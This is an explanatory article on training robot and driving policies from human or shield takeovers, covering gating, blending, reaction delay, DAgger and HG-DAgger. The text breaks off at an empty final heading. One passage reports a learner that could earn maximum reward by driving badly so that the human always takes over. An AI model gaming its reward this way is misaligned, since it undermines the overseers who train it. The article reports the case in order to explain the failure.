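# Learning from human or shield takeovers as demonstrations in reinforcement learning

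## What a takeover is and what it leaves in the data

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation, by letting it act and adjusting it based on the results. With a real car or robot arm, early mistakes can be expensive or dangerous, so engineers often have a watcher supervise the policy while it trains. The watcher may be a person, a shield (a program that checks each action and replaces those it judges unsafe), or another policy that already performs the task. When the watcher steps in, its action goes to the motors in place of the policy's. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies, lists two purposes for such interventions, preventing a failure and leaving a corrective training example at a state where the policy needed help.

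The learner is the policy in training, which papers also call the novice, student or agent. The intervener is the person or system that can replace the learner's actions. A takeover is one or more consecutive steps in which the intervener's action runs instead of the learner's. Researchers broadly agree that takeovers are worth learning from, but they disagree about what the learner should infer from one, so they have built different training rules.

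### The control loop

Training proceeds in short steps, often many per second. At each step the learner observes the state $s$ and proposes an action $a_n$. A gate then determines who controls the system. The gate can be a person who chooses when to take over, or a program. In the robot-learning system *UniIntervene* (2026), a risk score above a threshold triggers an override, and a person is available for cases the program does not resolve. If the learner keeps control, its proposed action runs. Otherwise the intervener supplies a takeover action $a_h$, which runs instead. The environment then moves to a next state $s'$ and the loop repeats.

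Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, write the gate as an indicator $I(s, a_n)$, equal to 1 when the intervener takes over and 0 when it does not. The executed action is then

$$\hat a = I(s, a_n)\,a_h + (1 - I(s, a_n))\,a_n .$$

Suppose the learner drives a car and each action is a pair, (steering, throttle), with steering running from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right). In a bend with a barrier on the right, the learner proposes (0.6, 0.8). The driver takes the wheel and gives (−0.6, 0.8), keeping the same throttle but steering equally hard to the left. The gate signal is 1 and the car receives the driver's action. The two actions differ by 1.2 in steering and 0 in throttle, and each vector has length 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. These values make it easy to work out by hand what a training rule does with the two actions.

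Over many steps the training data come from a mixture of learner and intervener, the behaviour policy. Li and colleagues give it as

$$\pi_b(a \mid s) = G(s)\,\pi_h(a \mid s) + \big[1 - I(s,a)\big]\,\pi_n(a \mid s), \qquad G(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_n}\big[I(s,a')\big] ,$$

where $\pi_n$ is the learner's policy, $\pi_h$ the intervener's, and $G(s)$ the probability that the learner proposes something the intervener will reject. Say the learner has two options in the bend, the hard right with probability 0.3 and a gentle left with probability 0.7, and the driver rejects only the hard right. Then $G(s)$ is 0.3. The gentle left keeps its 0.7, the driver's own action gets the remaining 0.3, and the hard right vanishes from what the car actually does. If the learner always proposes the same action in a given state, as Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) assume in *Learning from Active Human Involvement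 through Proxy Value Propagation*, the mixture becomes a plain switch: in each state either the learner acts or the intervener does.

The notation $I(s, a_n)$ implies that the gate responds to the current state and the current proposal. That suits a shield, which inspects each proposal before it runs, but it suits people less well. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, for about 200,000 steps in all. Relative to the best available action, the robot's actions were worth nearly the same whether or not a person took over at that step. The difference was in the steps before a takeover, when progress had stalled or reversed. *Q-OIL* therefore models the gate as a probability that depends on the recent history of states and actions. The study covers only eight people and three tasks, and a driver facing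 a barrier may well react to a single action. Still, it is safer to treat $I$ as a record of what the gate did than as an explanation of why. A person who steps in after ten poor steps may interrupt an eleventh that was fine. Li and colleagues encountered the same problem in driving, where a delay between the fault and the takeover can mark a correct, even rescuing, proposal as the faulty one.

### What a takeover step records

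A full log of one takeover step has five entries.

| Entry | Symbol | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| State | $s$ | The car in the bend, barrier on the right |
| Proposed action | $a_n$ | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Takeover action | $a_h$ | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Gate signal | $I$ | 1 |
| Next state | $s'$ | The car after steering left |

Not every system keeps all five. Peng and colleagues store takeover steps with both actions in one buffer (a collection of past steps sampled during training) and the learner's unassisted steps in another. In *I3L*, a system for correcting mobile robots, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) log the executed and proposed commands at every time step. They also mark the 15 frames before each takeover, so that each training method can treat those frames in its own way. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a replay buffer that holds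 the operator's command instead of the policy's proposed action, so methods that compare the two actions cannot use it. In their survey *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) argue that proposed and executed actions must stay separately identifiable, and that an episode a person rescued still counts as assisted even if the learner finishes it alone.

To record the learner's proposals throughout a takeover, the system must keep the learner running while someone else is in control. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, call this shadow mode. Their robot executes 20 actions per second. Every half second the policy proposes the next 1.5 seconds of motion, whoever is in control, and during a takeover the system stores these proposals without executing them. The stored proposals show what the learner would have done in states that the person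 reached and the learner might never have reached alone. In Wang (2026), *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, the robot instead has a whole trajectory planned in advance, so each takeover splits the episode into the part already executed, the planned remainder that never ran, and the person's correction.

In both arrangements, the next state results from the executed action. The example log shows where the car went after steering left, but not whether (0.6, 0.8) would have sent it into the barrier, scraped it along the side, or taken it safely past. We have to infer from the driver's decision to step in that the proposal was bad. A simulator that can save and restore its state could run both actions and compare them, but Peng and colleagues point out that replaying a potentially dangerous action on a road is not feasible.

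This gap does not arise at a silent step, where the intervener could have taken over but did not, because the learner's proposed action ran and produced the next state. The silence itself is harder to interpret. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, take it as a sign that the learner's action was good enough, though perhaps not what the expert would have done. But a supervisor may also fail to intervene because they are inattentive or slow. Silent steps usually become more common during training as the takeover rate, the share of training steps under the intervener's control, falls. Gao and colleagues caution that fewer interventions need not indicate improvement if failures increase.

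### Imitation and value learning

Two families of training methods can use these logs. The simpler is behavioural cloning, which is supervised learning on recorded state-action pairs. Given a dataset $D$ of such pairs, it looks for the policy that minimises

$$\sum_{(s,a)\in D} \ell(s,a,\pi), \qquad \text{for example } \ell(s,a,\pi) = -\log \pi(a \mid s),$$

so that the recorded actions become likely in the recorded states. It needs no reward. Its known weakness is drift. A small error takes the learner to a state slightly outside the demonstrations, where its next error is larger, and in theory the total shortfall can grow with the square of the episode length. DAgger, an algorithm from 2011, reduces that growth to linear by running the learner and asking an expert to label the states the learner actually visits. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, note that labelling states after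 the fact is often unnatural in driving or robotics, where timing matters. Takeovers supply the labels in passing, and HG-DAgger, a variant in which a person decides when to step in, trains on those.

The other family learns how good actions are. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the long-run return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards, with each later reward shrunk by a further factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Once the Q-values are right, acting well means picking the action with the highest one. Temporal-difference learning estimates them without waiting for the episode to end. It moves $Q(s,a)$ towards a target built from the next state, by minimising

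$$\left( Q(s,a) - \left( r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \right) \right)^2 .$$

If a step's reward is 0, the best action in the next state has a value of 0.5, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, then the target is 0.45. Repeating such updates over a whole buffer spreads value backwards from the steps where it arises to the steps that lead there. The reward $r$ usually comes from the environment and measures success at the task. Many takeover methods don't use this task reward and derive the values from the takeovers instead.

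The update requires an action, its reward and the state it led to, but a rejected proposal has no next state. The most obvious scheme, a reward of +1 for takeover actions and −1 for rejected proposals, therefore fails. Peng and colleagues explain that the +1 can enter the update but the −1 cannot. In a preliminary experiment, their learner failed however much help it received. With only the +1 taking effect, the learner could get the most reward by always driving badly, so that the person always took control and every step earned +1. One alternative is to set the Q-values of the two actions directly, without a reward. A Q-value built from takeovers in this way is called a proxy value, and two driving methods, HACO and PVP, use it.

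Takeover data also contain actions that the learner did not choose. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) separates the behaviour policy, which selects the actions during training, from the target policy, which training is meant to produce. Learning is off-policy when its updates use the value of an action other than the one the behaviour policy selected. The temporal-difference target above is off-policy because it uses the best action currently known in $s'$, whatever the driver did after steering left. Off-policy learning can therefore use the intervener's steps along with the learner's own and, in principle, produce a better policy than the mixture that generated the data. However, it cannot supply evidence about actions that nobody executed, so the Q-value of the hard right in the bend remains a guess until some rule sets it or the car tries the action and crashes.

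### Three readings of the same step

A learning algorithm can treat the driver's action as a label to copy, as a preference between two actions, or as an event indicating that something went wrong. The log does not determine which interpretation to use.

If we treat the takeover as a label, the right output in this bend is (−0.6, 0.8). Behavioural cloning can train on that label immediately, without using the proposal, but this assumes that the intervener's action is worth copying. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car can learn something from copying the driver, but it would do better to avoid the situation. Measurements by Teegavarapu and colleagues also cast doubt on the assumption. The corrections they recorded were worse than deliberate human demonstrations of the same tasks, as estimated by a separately trained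 reference policy.

Treating a takeover as a preference assumes only that the intervener's action, (−0.6, 0.8), is better than the learner's proposal, (0.6, 0.8), in this state. Both may be poor. Wang likewise compares the corrected trajectory with the plan it replaced. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) applies each comparison to the states that the learner is predicted to reach next as well. For a preference to be valid, the log must contain the proposal and the intervener must have objected to it, and the objection is doubtful when a person reacts to a long stall. Jiang and colleagues reduce that risk by showing the operator the upcoming motion in a headset. They also count the proposal on display when the operator lets go as accepted, so it is never recorded as rejected.

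Treated only as an event, the takeover gives no information about (−0.6, 0.8). RLIF, the method of Luo and colleagues, gives a reward of −1 to the step just before the takeover and 0 to every other step, then runs ordinary off-policy learning. The penalised step ran and led to the state where the driver took over, so the missing outcome causes no problem. In the example, the penalty applies to the car's action one step before the bend became alarming, and (0.6, 0.8) receives no direct penalty because it never ran. Yin and colleagues train a model to predict takeovers one step ahead and steer the learner away from states where one is likely. Both approaches depend on takeovers being timed to the learner's mistakes, and slow reactions make that timing less precise.

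The readings can be combined. Spencer and colleagues treat the early steps without intervention as good enough, the steps shortly before a takeover as bad, and the takeover steps as actions to copy. There is also some evidence that the readings draw on different information. Wang trained value functions on 876 corrections from 120 people. Those trained on preferences for the correction over the plan inferred the person's goal particularly well, and those trained on comparisons among the steps leading up to the takeover were strong at predicting corrections. Training on both kinds of comparison worked well for both tasks. The experiment tested models of what people want and did not train a robot to act, so it is only indirect evidence about which reading produces the better learner.

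The choice of how to read a takeover determines what a training rule does with the proposed action. The rule may discard it, rank it below the takeover action, assign it a low value, or ignore it and penalise an earlier step. The choice also affects whether the learner can do better than the intervener. A learner that copies this driver perfectly will take the bend as the driver does, including the last-moment swerve. One that learns to avoid takeovers might enter the bend more slowly and never need the swerve, but it relies on the driver's objections to learn what good driving is. If the driver never objects to tailgating, a learner with no other source of reward gets no signal to stop doing it.

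## Collecting takeovers from people

Before choosing a training rule, a team has to decide what triggers a takeover, how control passes between the learner and the person, and how long the person keeps control. These choices affect how much work the person does and what a training rule can infer from the log.

### Who triggers the takeover

In a human-gated system such as HG-DAgger, the person watches the learner and takes over when they see fit, so every takeover means the person objected to something the learner was doing. The person must watch constantly, which becomes impractical when one person supervises several robots. In a robot-gated system, a program monitors the learner and calls the person, who can do other work in the meantime.

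Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, present a robot-gated method that calls the person when a state is novel or risky. To measure novelty, the system trains several copies of the policy on different resamples of the person's data and computes the variance of their actions. Where the copies disagree, the data offer little guidance. Risk covers familiar states in which a small error ruins the task. The system learns a Q-value $Q_G(s,a)$, the discounted probability of reaching the goal under the current learner, and defines

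$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - Q_G(s,a).$$

A takeover starts if either score exceeds its threshold. It ends only when the learner's and the person's actions nearly agree and the risk has fallen below a second, stricter threshold. Users state a budget for how often the program may call the person, rather than tuning the thresholds by hand. The program uses the scores seen so far to set the thresholds for starting a takeover. With a budget of 0.01, each starting threshold is the 99th percentile of its scores.

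In a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, the learner trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 73 of 100 trials, against 57 for HG-DAgger. Without either the novelty test or the risk test, success fell to 49. ThriftyDAgger asked the person to take over 0.88 times per successful episode, while HG-DAgger users stepped in 1.49 times. But ThriftyDAgger used 43.6 human actions per episode against 20.3, so some of its advantage may come from having about twice as much human data. On a physical cable-routing task, where the two methods used similar numbers of human actions, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 trials and HG-DAgger in 10, a difference too small to show which is better.

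The case for robot gating is stronger with several robots. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots. The robots completed 9.2 tasks per session with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger, even though the ThriftyDAgger users also played a memory game between calls. These figures measure the output of a supervised fleet, not how well the learner performs alone.

Disagreement between copies of a policy can also be a poor guide to when the learner needs help. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) show a simulated drive in which the car ahead turns suddenly and the person takes over, while the disagreement score stays low. Later, the score triggers a call on a curve that the learner already handles. Their method instead uses human-gated takeovers to train a value function that predicts when the person would take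 over. The function assigns −1 to the person's actions and +1 to learner actions that differ from them by more than a set amount. The system calls the person when the learner's proposed action has a high value, so calls become rarer as the learner's actions come to match the person's. They report a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in takeover cost and learning efficiency.

When a robot gate triggers a takeover, whichever score it uses, the person may have no objection to the proposed action, so ranking their action above it is a guess. A method that penalises the step before a takeover would teach the learner to avoid whatever triggers the gate, including states that are merely unfamiliar. Copying the takeover action, as ThriftyDAgger does, is less affected.

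Even when the learner only copies the expert, the timing of the takeover matters. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the timing in a simulated drawer task, with a programmed expert that always finished the episode. After training on equal numbers of expert actions, the learner succeeded in 42% of trials when the expert had taken over immediately and in 78% when it had taken over at step 80. Early takeovers use up expert actions on movements the learner can already make, while late ones can miss part of what it needs to learn. After each takeover, TimelyDAgger adjusts its threshold for calling the expert by comparing the expert's first moves with what the learner did just before and would have done next. If the expert starts by reversing the robot's motion, the method calls the expert sooner next time. If there is no reversal and the learner would have moved in much the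 same way, it calls later.

Teams that let a person decide when to take over sometimes write down rules for that decision. The protocol in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) has the operator complete the first three to five episodes. After that, the operator lets the robot explore until time runs out, even after a severe deviation, and gives another full demonstration only after five failures in a row. Under such rules, a step without intervention can't count as approval, because the operator may see an obvious mistake and leave it uncorrected as instructed.

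### Switching control or blending it

Most systems hand over control completely. Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, execute a weighted average of the two actions while the person is correcting the robot:

$$\hat a = (1-\alpha)\,a_h + \alpha\,a_n .$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the person has full control, and at $\alpha = 1$ the learner does. Keeping $\alpha$ fixed can be dangerous. In the bend from the earlier example, the driver steers left (−0.6, 0.8) and the learner steers right (0.6, 0.8). With $\alpha = 0.5$, these average to (0, 0.8), so the car drives straight on.

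BlenDAgger, designed for robot arms, therefore recalculates $\alpha$ at every step, separately for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation. The learner's share shrinks when the two commands point in different directions, when the current observation is far from the training data, or when the person pushes the controller hard. Applied to steering alone, the rule would give the driver almost full control because the commands are opposite. To avoid jolts, the system also averages each new $\alpha$ with the previous one. Starting from $\alpha = 1$, the car's steering would be 0 on the first step, −0.3 on the second and −0.45 on the third. On the simulated arm, the robot took a median of 0.20 seconds to follow the person's command closely, compared with 0.15 for HG-DAgger and 1.15 for a fixed $\alpha$ of 0.5.

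Two of the paper's authors provided the corrections for the main comparison. After five rounds, the BlenDAgger learner succeeded in 50% of trials at scooping almonds and 70% at stowing a can in a cupboard, compared with 15% and 40% for HG-DAgger. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, but BlenDAgger led in every round on both tasks. Fourteen novices also worked faster with blending, though they didn't report a lower workload. Learners trained on the novices' data improved much less. Smith and colleagues suggest that blending helps because control changes more smoothly and the robot stays closer to movements it has already seen.

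Blending makes it less clear which action should serve as the label for a takeover. During the experienced operators' corrections the average $\alpha$ was 0.50, so about half of each executed correction came from the learner, and BlenDAgger trains on the blend. On a simulated coffee task, training on the person's commands alone gave success rates of 0%, 5% and 23% over three rounds, against 8%, 15% and 27% for the blend. One possible reason is that operators push harder when the learner's action opposes theirs, so their commands overstate the movement they want. A method that compares the person's command with the learner's proposal would need a log that records the command, the proposal and the blend separately.

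With full switching, operators hesitate or make abrupt adjustments as they pick up the controls, so the 96-robot system in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) discards the first few steps of every takeover.

### Short and frequent, or long and rare

Each takeover costs the person time beyond the actions themselves, since they must stop what they are doing and work out what the robot is up to. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, write this burden as

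$$B = L \cdot C + D ,$$

where $C$ is the number of switches in either direction, $L$ the time each switch takes, and $D$ the number of actions the person performs. Ten takeovers of two actions cost $20L + 20$, and two takeovers of ten actions cost $4L + 20$. If a switch takes as long as five actions, that is 120 against 40 for the same amount of data.

LazyDAgger lengthens takeovers by using a stricter threshold for returning control than for requesting help, an arrangement that ThriftyDAgger later adopted. With a single threshold, control tends to switch back and forth while the learner stays near it. In three simulated movement tasks, LazyDAgger cut switches by an average of 60% compared with its predecessor, SafeDAgger, without losing performance. The supervisor in these tasks was a trained policy, so the experiment did not test whether people find long takeovers easier or give better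 corrections during them.

Longer takeovers can also waste effort, because the extra steps may only repeat what the learner already does well. In urban navigation tests for *AURA* (2026), holding control for one to three seconds at a time reduced the number of takeovers but increased the total time under human control.

What the person does during a long takeover also matters. *RaC* (2025) separates recovery, in which the person brings the robot back to a familiar state, from correction, in which they continue the task. Conventional takeovers contained three to ten times as much correction as recovery. *RaC* also ends the episode when the takeover ends. In simulation, this worked better than letting the learner continue, possibly because the states reached by continuing depend on both the person and the learner, and the learner would seldom reach them alone.

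### How people intervene in practice

The most detailed evidence on people's takeovers comes from the eight-person study by Teegavarapu and colleagues. The participants had all controlled robots remotely before. Each supervised a robot arm on three tasks from Robomimic, a set of simulated pick-and-place and assembly problems. The 24 runs produced about 2,000 episodes, and people were in control for roughly 40,000 of the 200,000 steps. Participants watched two camera views and used a desktop controller that could move, open and close the gripper but not rotate it. During the runs, the learner trained by off-policy reinforcement learning on both its own steps and the participants'.

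To score the takeovers, the researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task, along with its Q-values $Q^*(s,a)$ and state values $V^*(s)$, the return to expect from a state when the reference policy acts. The only reward came at success, so a state $d$ steps from the goal has a value of about $\gamma^d$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a state 50 steps away is worth 0.61 and one 60 steps away 0.55. Taking logarithms turns these values back into steps and gives a score for any action:

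$$\text{Subopt}(s,a) = \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s,a^*)}, \qquad n(s,a) = \log_\gamma Q^*(s,a) .$$

Here $a^*$ is the reference policy's action and $n(s,a)$ is the number of steps to the goal after action $a$. An action that leads to the goal in 60 steps when 50 were possible scores 1.2.

**People step in when progress stalls.** The pattern described earlier, in which takeovers follow a stall and not a single bad action, held for every participant and every task. The study measures progress as the change in $V^*$ over the last $k$ steps and models the probability of a takeover as

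$$g = \begin{cases} p_1 & \text{if } V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k}) < \delta, \\ p_0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The fitted values are $k = 9$, $\delta = -0.158$, $p_1 = 0.599$ and $p_0 = 0.377$. Because $\delta$ is negative, the model's trigger is a loss of progress, not just a pause. For a robot 50 steps from the goal, losing 0.158 of value means ending up about 80 steps away, as might happen when it drops an object. On held-out data, the model identified 61% of takeovers, and 17.5% of its predictions were correct. For a rule based on the current action, the figures were 45% and 11%. Progress predicts takeovers better than the current action does, but most of their timing remains unexplained.

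*MILE* (2025) offers a rival account, in which people compare the action they would take with the one they expect from the robot, and are more likely to intervene when their own seems much better. Teegavarapu and colleagues did not test their model against this account. Their participants also intervened when they judged the robot's behaviour unsuccessful or its progress insufficient. If the briefing described the task that way, the finding partly reflects the instructions.

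If people decide when to take over based on the agent's progress, their actions can still serve as labels, because copying those actions doesn't require judging the action the agent proposed. Methods that treat the proposed action as rejected do require that judgment, and a takeover prompted by a stall doesn't provide it.

**Takeovers are worse than ordinary demonstrations.** Takeover actions had a mean suboptimality of 3.16, compared with 1.91 for human demonstrations of the same tasks and 1.00, by definition, for the reference policy. In 83% of takeovers, the robot made less progress toward the goal per step than under the reference policy, and in 30% it ended up further from the goal.

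Skill may not explain the whole gap, because takeovers happen in awkward positions and the ratio depends on the distance to success. Four wasted steps give a ratio of 3 when success was two steps away, but only 1.08 when it was 50 steps away. Still, a learner that treated these actions as correct labels would also copy the delays.

Takeovers aren't reliable as preferences either. The person's action had a higher $Q^*$ than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, so if the reference values are right, a rule that always ranks the takeover action higher would be wrong at least 30% of the time. *ROVE* (2026) likewise treats takeovers on humanoid robots, which are harder to control, as data of mixed quality.

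**In the states where people had taken over, the fully trained learner preferred different actions from theirs.** The reference values rated the learner's actions at least as highly as the human ones. Teegavarapu and colleagues attribute the difference to there being several ways to solve the task, such as grasping an object from the left or the right, because people and learners both succeeded in roughly 70% to 80% of attempts. This evidence is indirect, since the human actions would also score lower if they were simply worse.

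If the explanation is right, a good takeover action can still be the wrong label for this learner. A policy that has started to grasp from the right and then trains on left-side corrections may learn to do both, or settle on a movement in between that misses the object. The researchers' method, Q-OIL, therefore uses takeovers to guide exploration.

The study has limits besides its small size. Each task kept the same starting position and goal, and a failed grasp in simulation does no damage, so participants could safely wait before stepping in. The standard of comparison is a learned policy, whose value estimates may be least reliable in the unusual states where people step in.

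### Reaction delay and misplaced blame

People may take over late because they deliberately wait to see whether progress resumes, because they are distracted, or because reacting takes time. In *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022), an operator's average reaction time was 2 seconds, or about 15 robot actions. Suppose the learner makes a mistake at step 100 and the person takes over at step 115. A method that treats the learner's proposed action at the takeover as rejected penalises the action at step 115, while RLIF penalises step 114. By then the learner may already be correcting the mistake, so either method can penalise the recovery.

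Temporal-difference learning reduces the problem of late takeovers for RLIF because it spreads the penalty back to earlier steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty of −1 at step 114 is worth about −0.87 at step 100 if the same steps always follow. Given enough data, the learner can work out that takeovers follow the original mistake. However, the harmless steps in between are also penalized until the learner has seen them end well in other episodes. Copying the takeover actions doesn't spread any signal back to earlier steps, so late takeovers teach the learner only the late rescue.

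In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) measured how much late takeovers reduced HG-DAgger's performance on a simulated humanoid, using a programmed expert and datasets of equal size. Average reward fell from 4,165 with short delays to 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones.

Shifting the blame back by a fixed number of steps does not solve the problem, because the delay varies. In *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), two operators watched 100 videos of robot failures five times each and marked when they would intervene. For both operators, more than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second between viewings, and for one of them, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices stepped in earlier than experienced users, who gave the robot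 more time to correct itself. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026), many participants waited until almost the end of the task, when a correction could reveal little about what they wanted.

Blaming every step in a long window before the takeover also works poorly. Zhu and colleagues tried this with the method of Spencer and colleagues, using a 30-step window, and the poor results suggest that the window contained good steps as well as bad ones. Zhu and colleagues instead ask the person afterwards how late each takeover was, on a four-point scale from a minor mistake to a crash that the person could no longer prevent. The system then learns a cost for each action by comparing stretches that led to a takeover with stretches that didn't, taking the reported lateness into account. In simulated highway driving, the resulting learner crashed or left the road in 34% of runs,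 compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. With cruder lateness labels, its rate rose to 58%.

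## Imitating the takeover action

Imitating the takeover action uses less of the logged data than any other way of learning from a takeover. The approach is based on DAgger, whose guarantee that error grows linearly with the task horizon requires more labels than takeovers provide. Later methods differ mainly in how they compensate for the missing labels.

### DAgger and its guarantee

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) showed how cloned policies drift in Super Mario Bros. The expert, a planning program, always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so its demonstrations never included Mario standing against one. The cloned player often got stuck there, and extra demonstrations did not help.

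In each round of DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the current policy acts, and the expert labels every state visited with the action the expert would take there. The algorithm adds these state-action pairs to those from earlier rounds and trains a new policy on all of them. The expert may also execute a share $\beta$ of the actions in the early rounds, so that a poor first policy does not fill the data with states that a better one would never reach. After the last round, DAgger returns the policy that does best in validation.

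Let $J(\pi)$ be the total cost of running policy $\pi$ for $T$ steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1, and let $\pi^*$ be the expert. If a cloned policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the expert's states, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon ,$$

and in some problems the extra cost really does grow with the square of $T$. For DAgger the bound is

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\epsilon_N + O(1) .$$

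Here $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any single policy could achieve over all the states from $N$ rounds, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. The last term does not grow with $T$. With 100 steps and an error rate of 1% for both bounds, the first bound on the extra cost is 100, which is the worst possible score. If $u$ is 5, the second bound is 5 plus the constant.

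The proof starts with the expert in control for all $T$ steps and hands the learner one more step at a time. Each additional step costs at most $u$ times the probability that the learner errs there, and $T$ such steps add up to $uT\epsilon$. The argument works only if the error rate refers to states that the learner itself reaches, so the expert has to label those states. The full guarantee has further conditions:

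- Some policy of the chosen type must fit all the labels well, or $\epsilon_N$ will be large.
- The training procedure must be "no-regret", meaning that its average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. Ross and colleagues rely on a strongly convex loss for this, a condition that neural networks generally don't meet.
- The expert's share of control must shrink towards zero, and the number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to $uT$.
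- The expert must be able to recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps. If one slip ruins the rest of the episode, $u$ grows with $T$ and the bound becomes quadratic again.

In a racing game with a human expert, Ross and colleagues found that cloning did not improve with more laps of data. After 15 rounds of one lap each, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the track.

### HG-DAgger

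People find it hard to give labels while the learner has some or all of the control. If the learner has full control, the person turns a steering wheel that has no effect on the car. If control switches at random from step to step, the car responds only some of the time, which feels like a delay. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that people then change how they steer, often by overcorrecting, which makes their labels worse. Its method, human-gated DAgger, records labels only while the person has uninterrupted control.

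The gate $g$ depends on a permitted set $P$, the states that the person considers safe. It equals 1, giving the person control, when the state $x$ lies outside $P$, and 0 otherwise. The learner acts on an observation $o$ of $x$, since a driver may see things that the learner's sensors miss. The new data from round $i$ are the takeover steps alone:

$$D_i = \{(o_t,\ \pi_h(x_t)) : g(x_t) = 1\} .$$

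HG-DAgger adds $D_i$ to a dataset that began with ordinary demonstrations, retrains the policy by cloning, and starts the next round.

It also estimates where the finished policy will be unsafe. The learner consists of several neural networks, and its "doubt" is the length of the vector of variances among their outputs. If the networks' steering commands have a variance of 0.03 and their throttle commands 0.04, the doubt is 0.05. Whenever the person takes over, the system logs the doubt. It then sets a threshold at the mean of the last quarter of the log, which would be the last ten of 40 takeovers. Later takeovers are more relevant because the policy by then resembles the final one. The threshold is not used in training. In simulation, policies that started in states below the threshold had 0.61 collisions and 0.61 road departures per kilometre, compared with 7.53 and 12.09 for those that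 started above it.

In the main experiment, a car had to weave between stationary cars placed about every 30 metres on a two-lane, one-way road. Kelly and colleagues first cloned a policy from 10,000 expert labels, then refined it over five rounds with cloning, DAgger or HG-DAgger. Each round added 2,000 labels, except the last HG-DAgger round, which added fewer because the learner seldom needed help. On eight simulated obstacle layouts, collision and road-departure rates fell faster and more steadily with HG-DAgger than with the other two methods. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, as the learner's share of control grew, and Kelly and colleagues suspect that the feeling of delay spoiled the labels.

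They also trained and tested policies on a real car that drove among simulated obstacles. The results cover 5,000 samples per method, which is about a kilometre of driving for cloning and DAgger.

| Method | Collisions | Collisions per km | Road departures | Departures per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1 | 0.97 | 6 | 5.84 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1.02 | 1 | 1.02 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

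Kelly and colleagues warn that the road test was small. A difference of one collision and one departure is too small to show whether HG-DAgger is better than DAgger. The evidence that it improves on cloning is stronger, since cloning had six departures and HG-DAgger had none.

*Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, 2018) uses nearly the same rule to land a simulated quadrotor on a small platform. A person demonstrates the task and then supervises, and the system adds only the takeover steps to the demonstrations. It updates the policy as the data arrive rather than at the end of each round. With the same amount of human interaction, this policy landed more reliably than one trained on demonstrations alone, and it needed 32% less data on average to reach the same performance.

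In the bend from the running example, HG-DAgger stores the state with the driver's action (−0.6, 0.8) and throws away the learner's proposal (0.6, 0.8). It also throws away every silent step. If the learner drove 950 of the last 1,000 steps, only 50 enter the dataset. The proposal matters only because the current policy still produces it when training begins, which gives a squared error of

$$(0.6-(-0.6))^2 + (0.8-0.8)^2 = 1.44 .$$

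One gradient step of size 0.1, applied directly to the action, would move the steering from 0.6 to 0.36, and further steps would bring it to −0.6. The error measures distance from the driver's action, not danger. If negative throttle means braking, a proposal of (−0.6, −0.4), steering left while braking, would also have an error of 1.44, although the driver might well have allowed it.

### What remains of the guarantee

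DAgger's bound only partly carries over to HG-DAgger. The bound depends on an error rate averaged over every state the learner visits, but takeovers provide labels only in states where the expert has control. Spencer and colleagues prove that the learner will imitate the recoveries nearly as well as any policy in its class could, but also show that it may do arbitrarily badly at avoiding the need for them.

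Their counterexample has two forks. At the first, turning right leads to safety, while turning left leads to a second fork where the expert always takes over and goes left. A learner that turns left at both forks copies every takeover but still needs rescuing in every episode. One that turns right at the first fork never needs help. Both learners have zero imitation loss because no takeover provides a label at the first fork.

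HG-DAgger, as Kelly and colleagues ran it, is less exposed to this problem because it starts from full demonstrations, in which the expert would presumably turn right. But those demonstrations are its only data for states where the person does not take over, so in those states the learner is no better protected than under ordinary behavioral cloning. This weakness matters most where the demonstrations are sparse, or where the learner has drifted into states the expert never visited and the person has not yet reacted.

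### Keeping the learner's own steps

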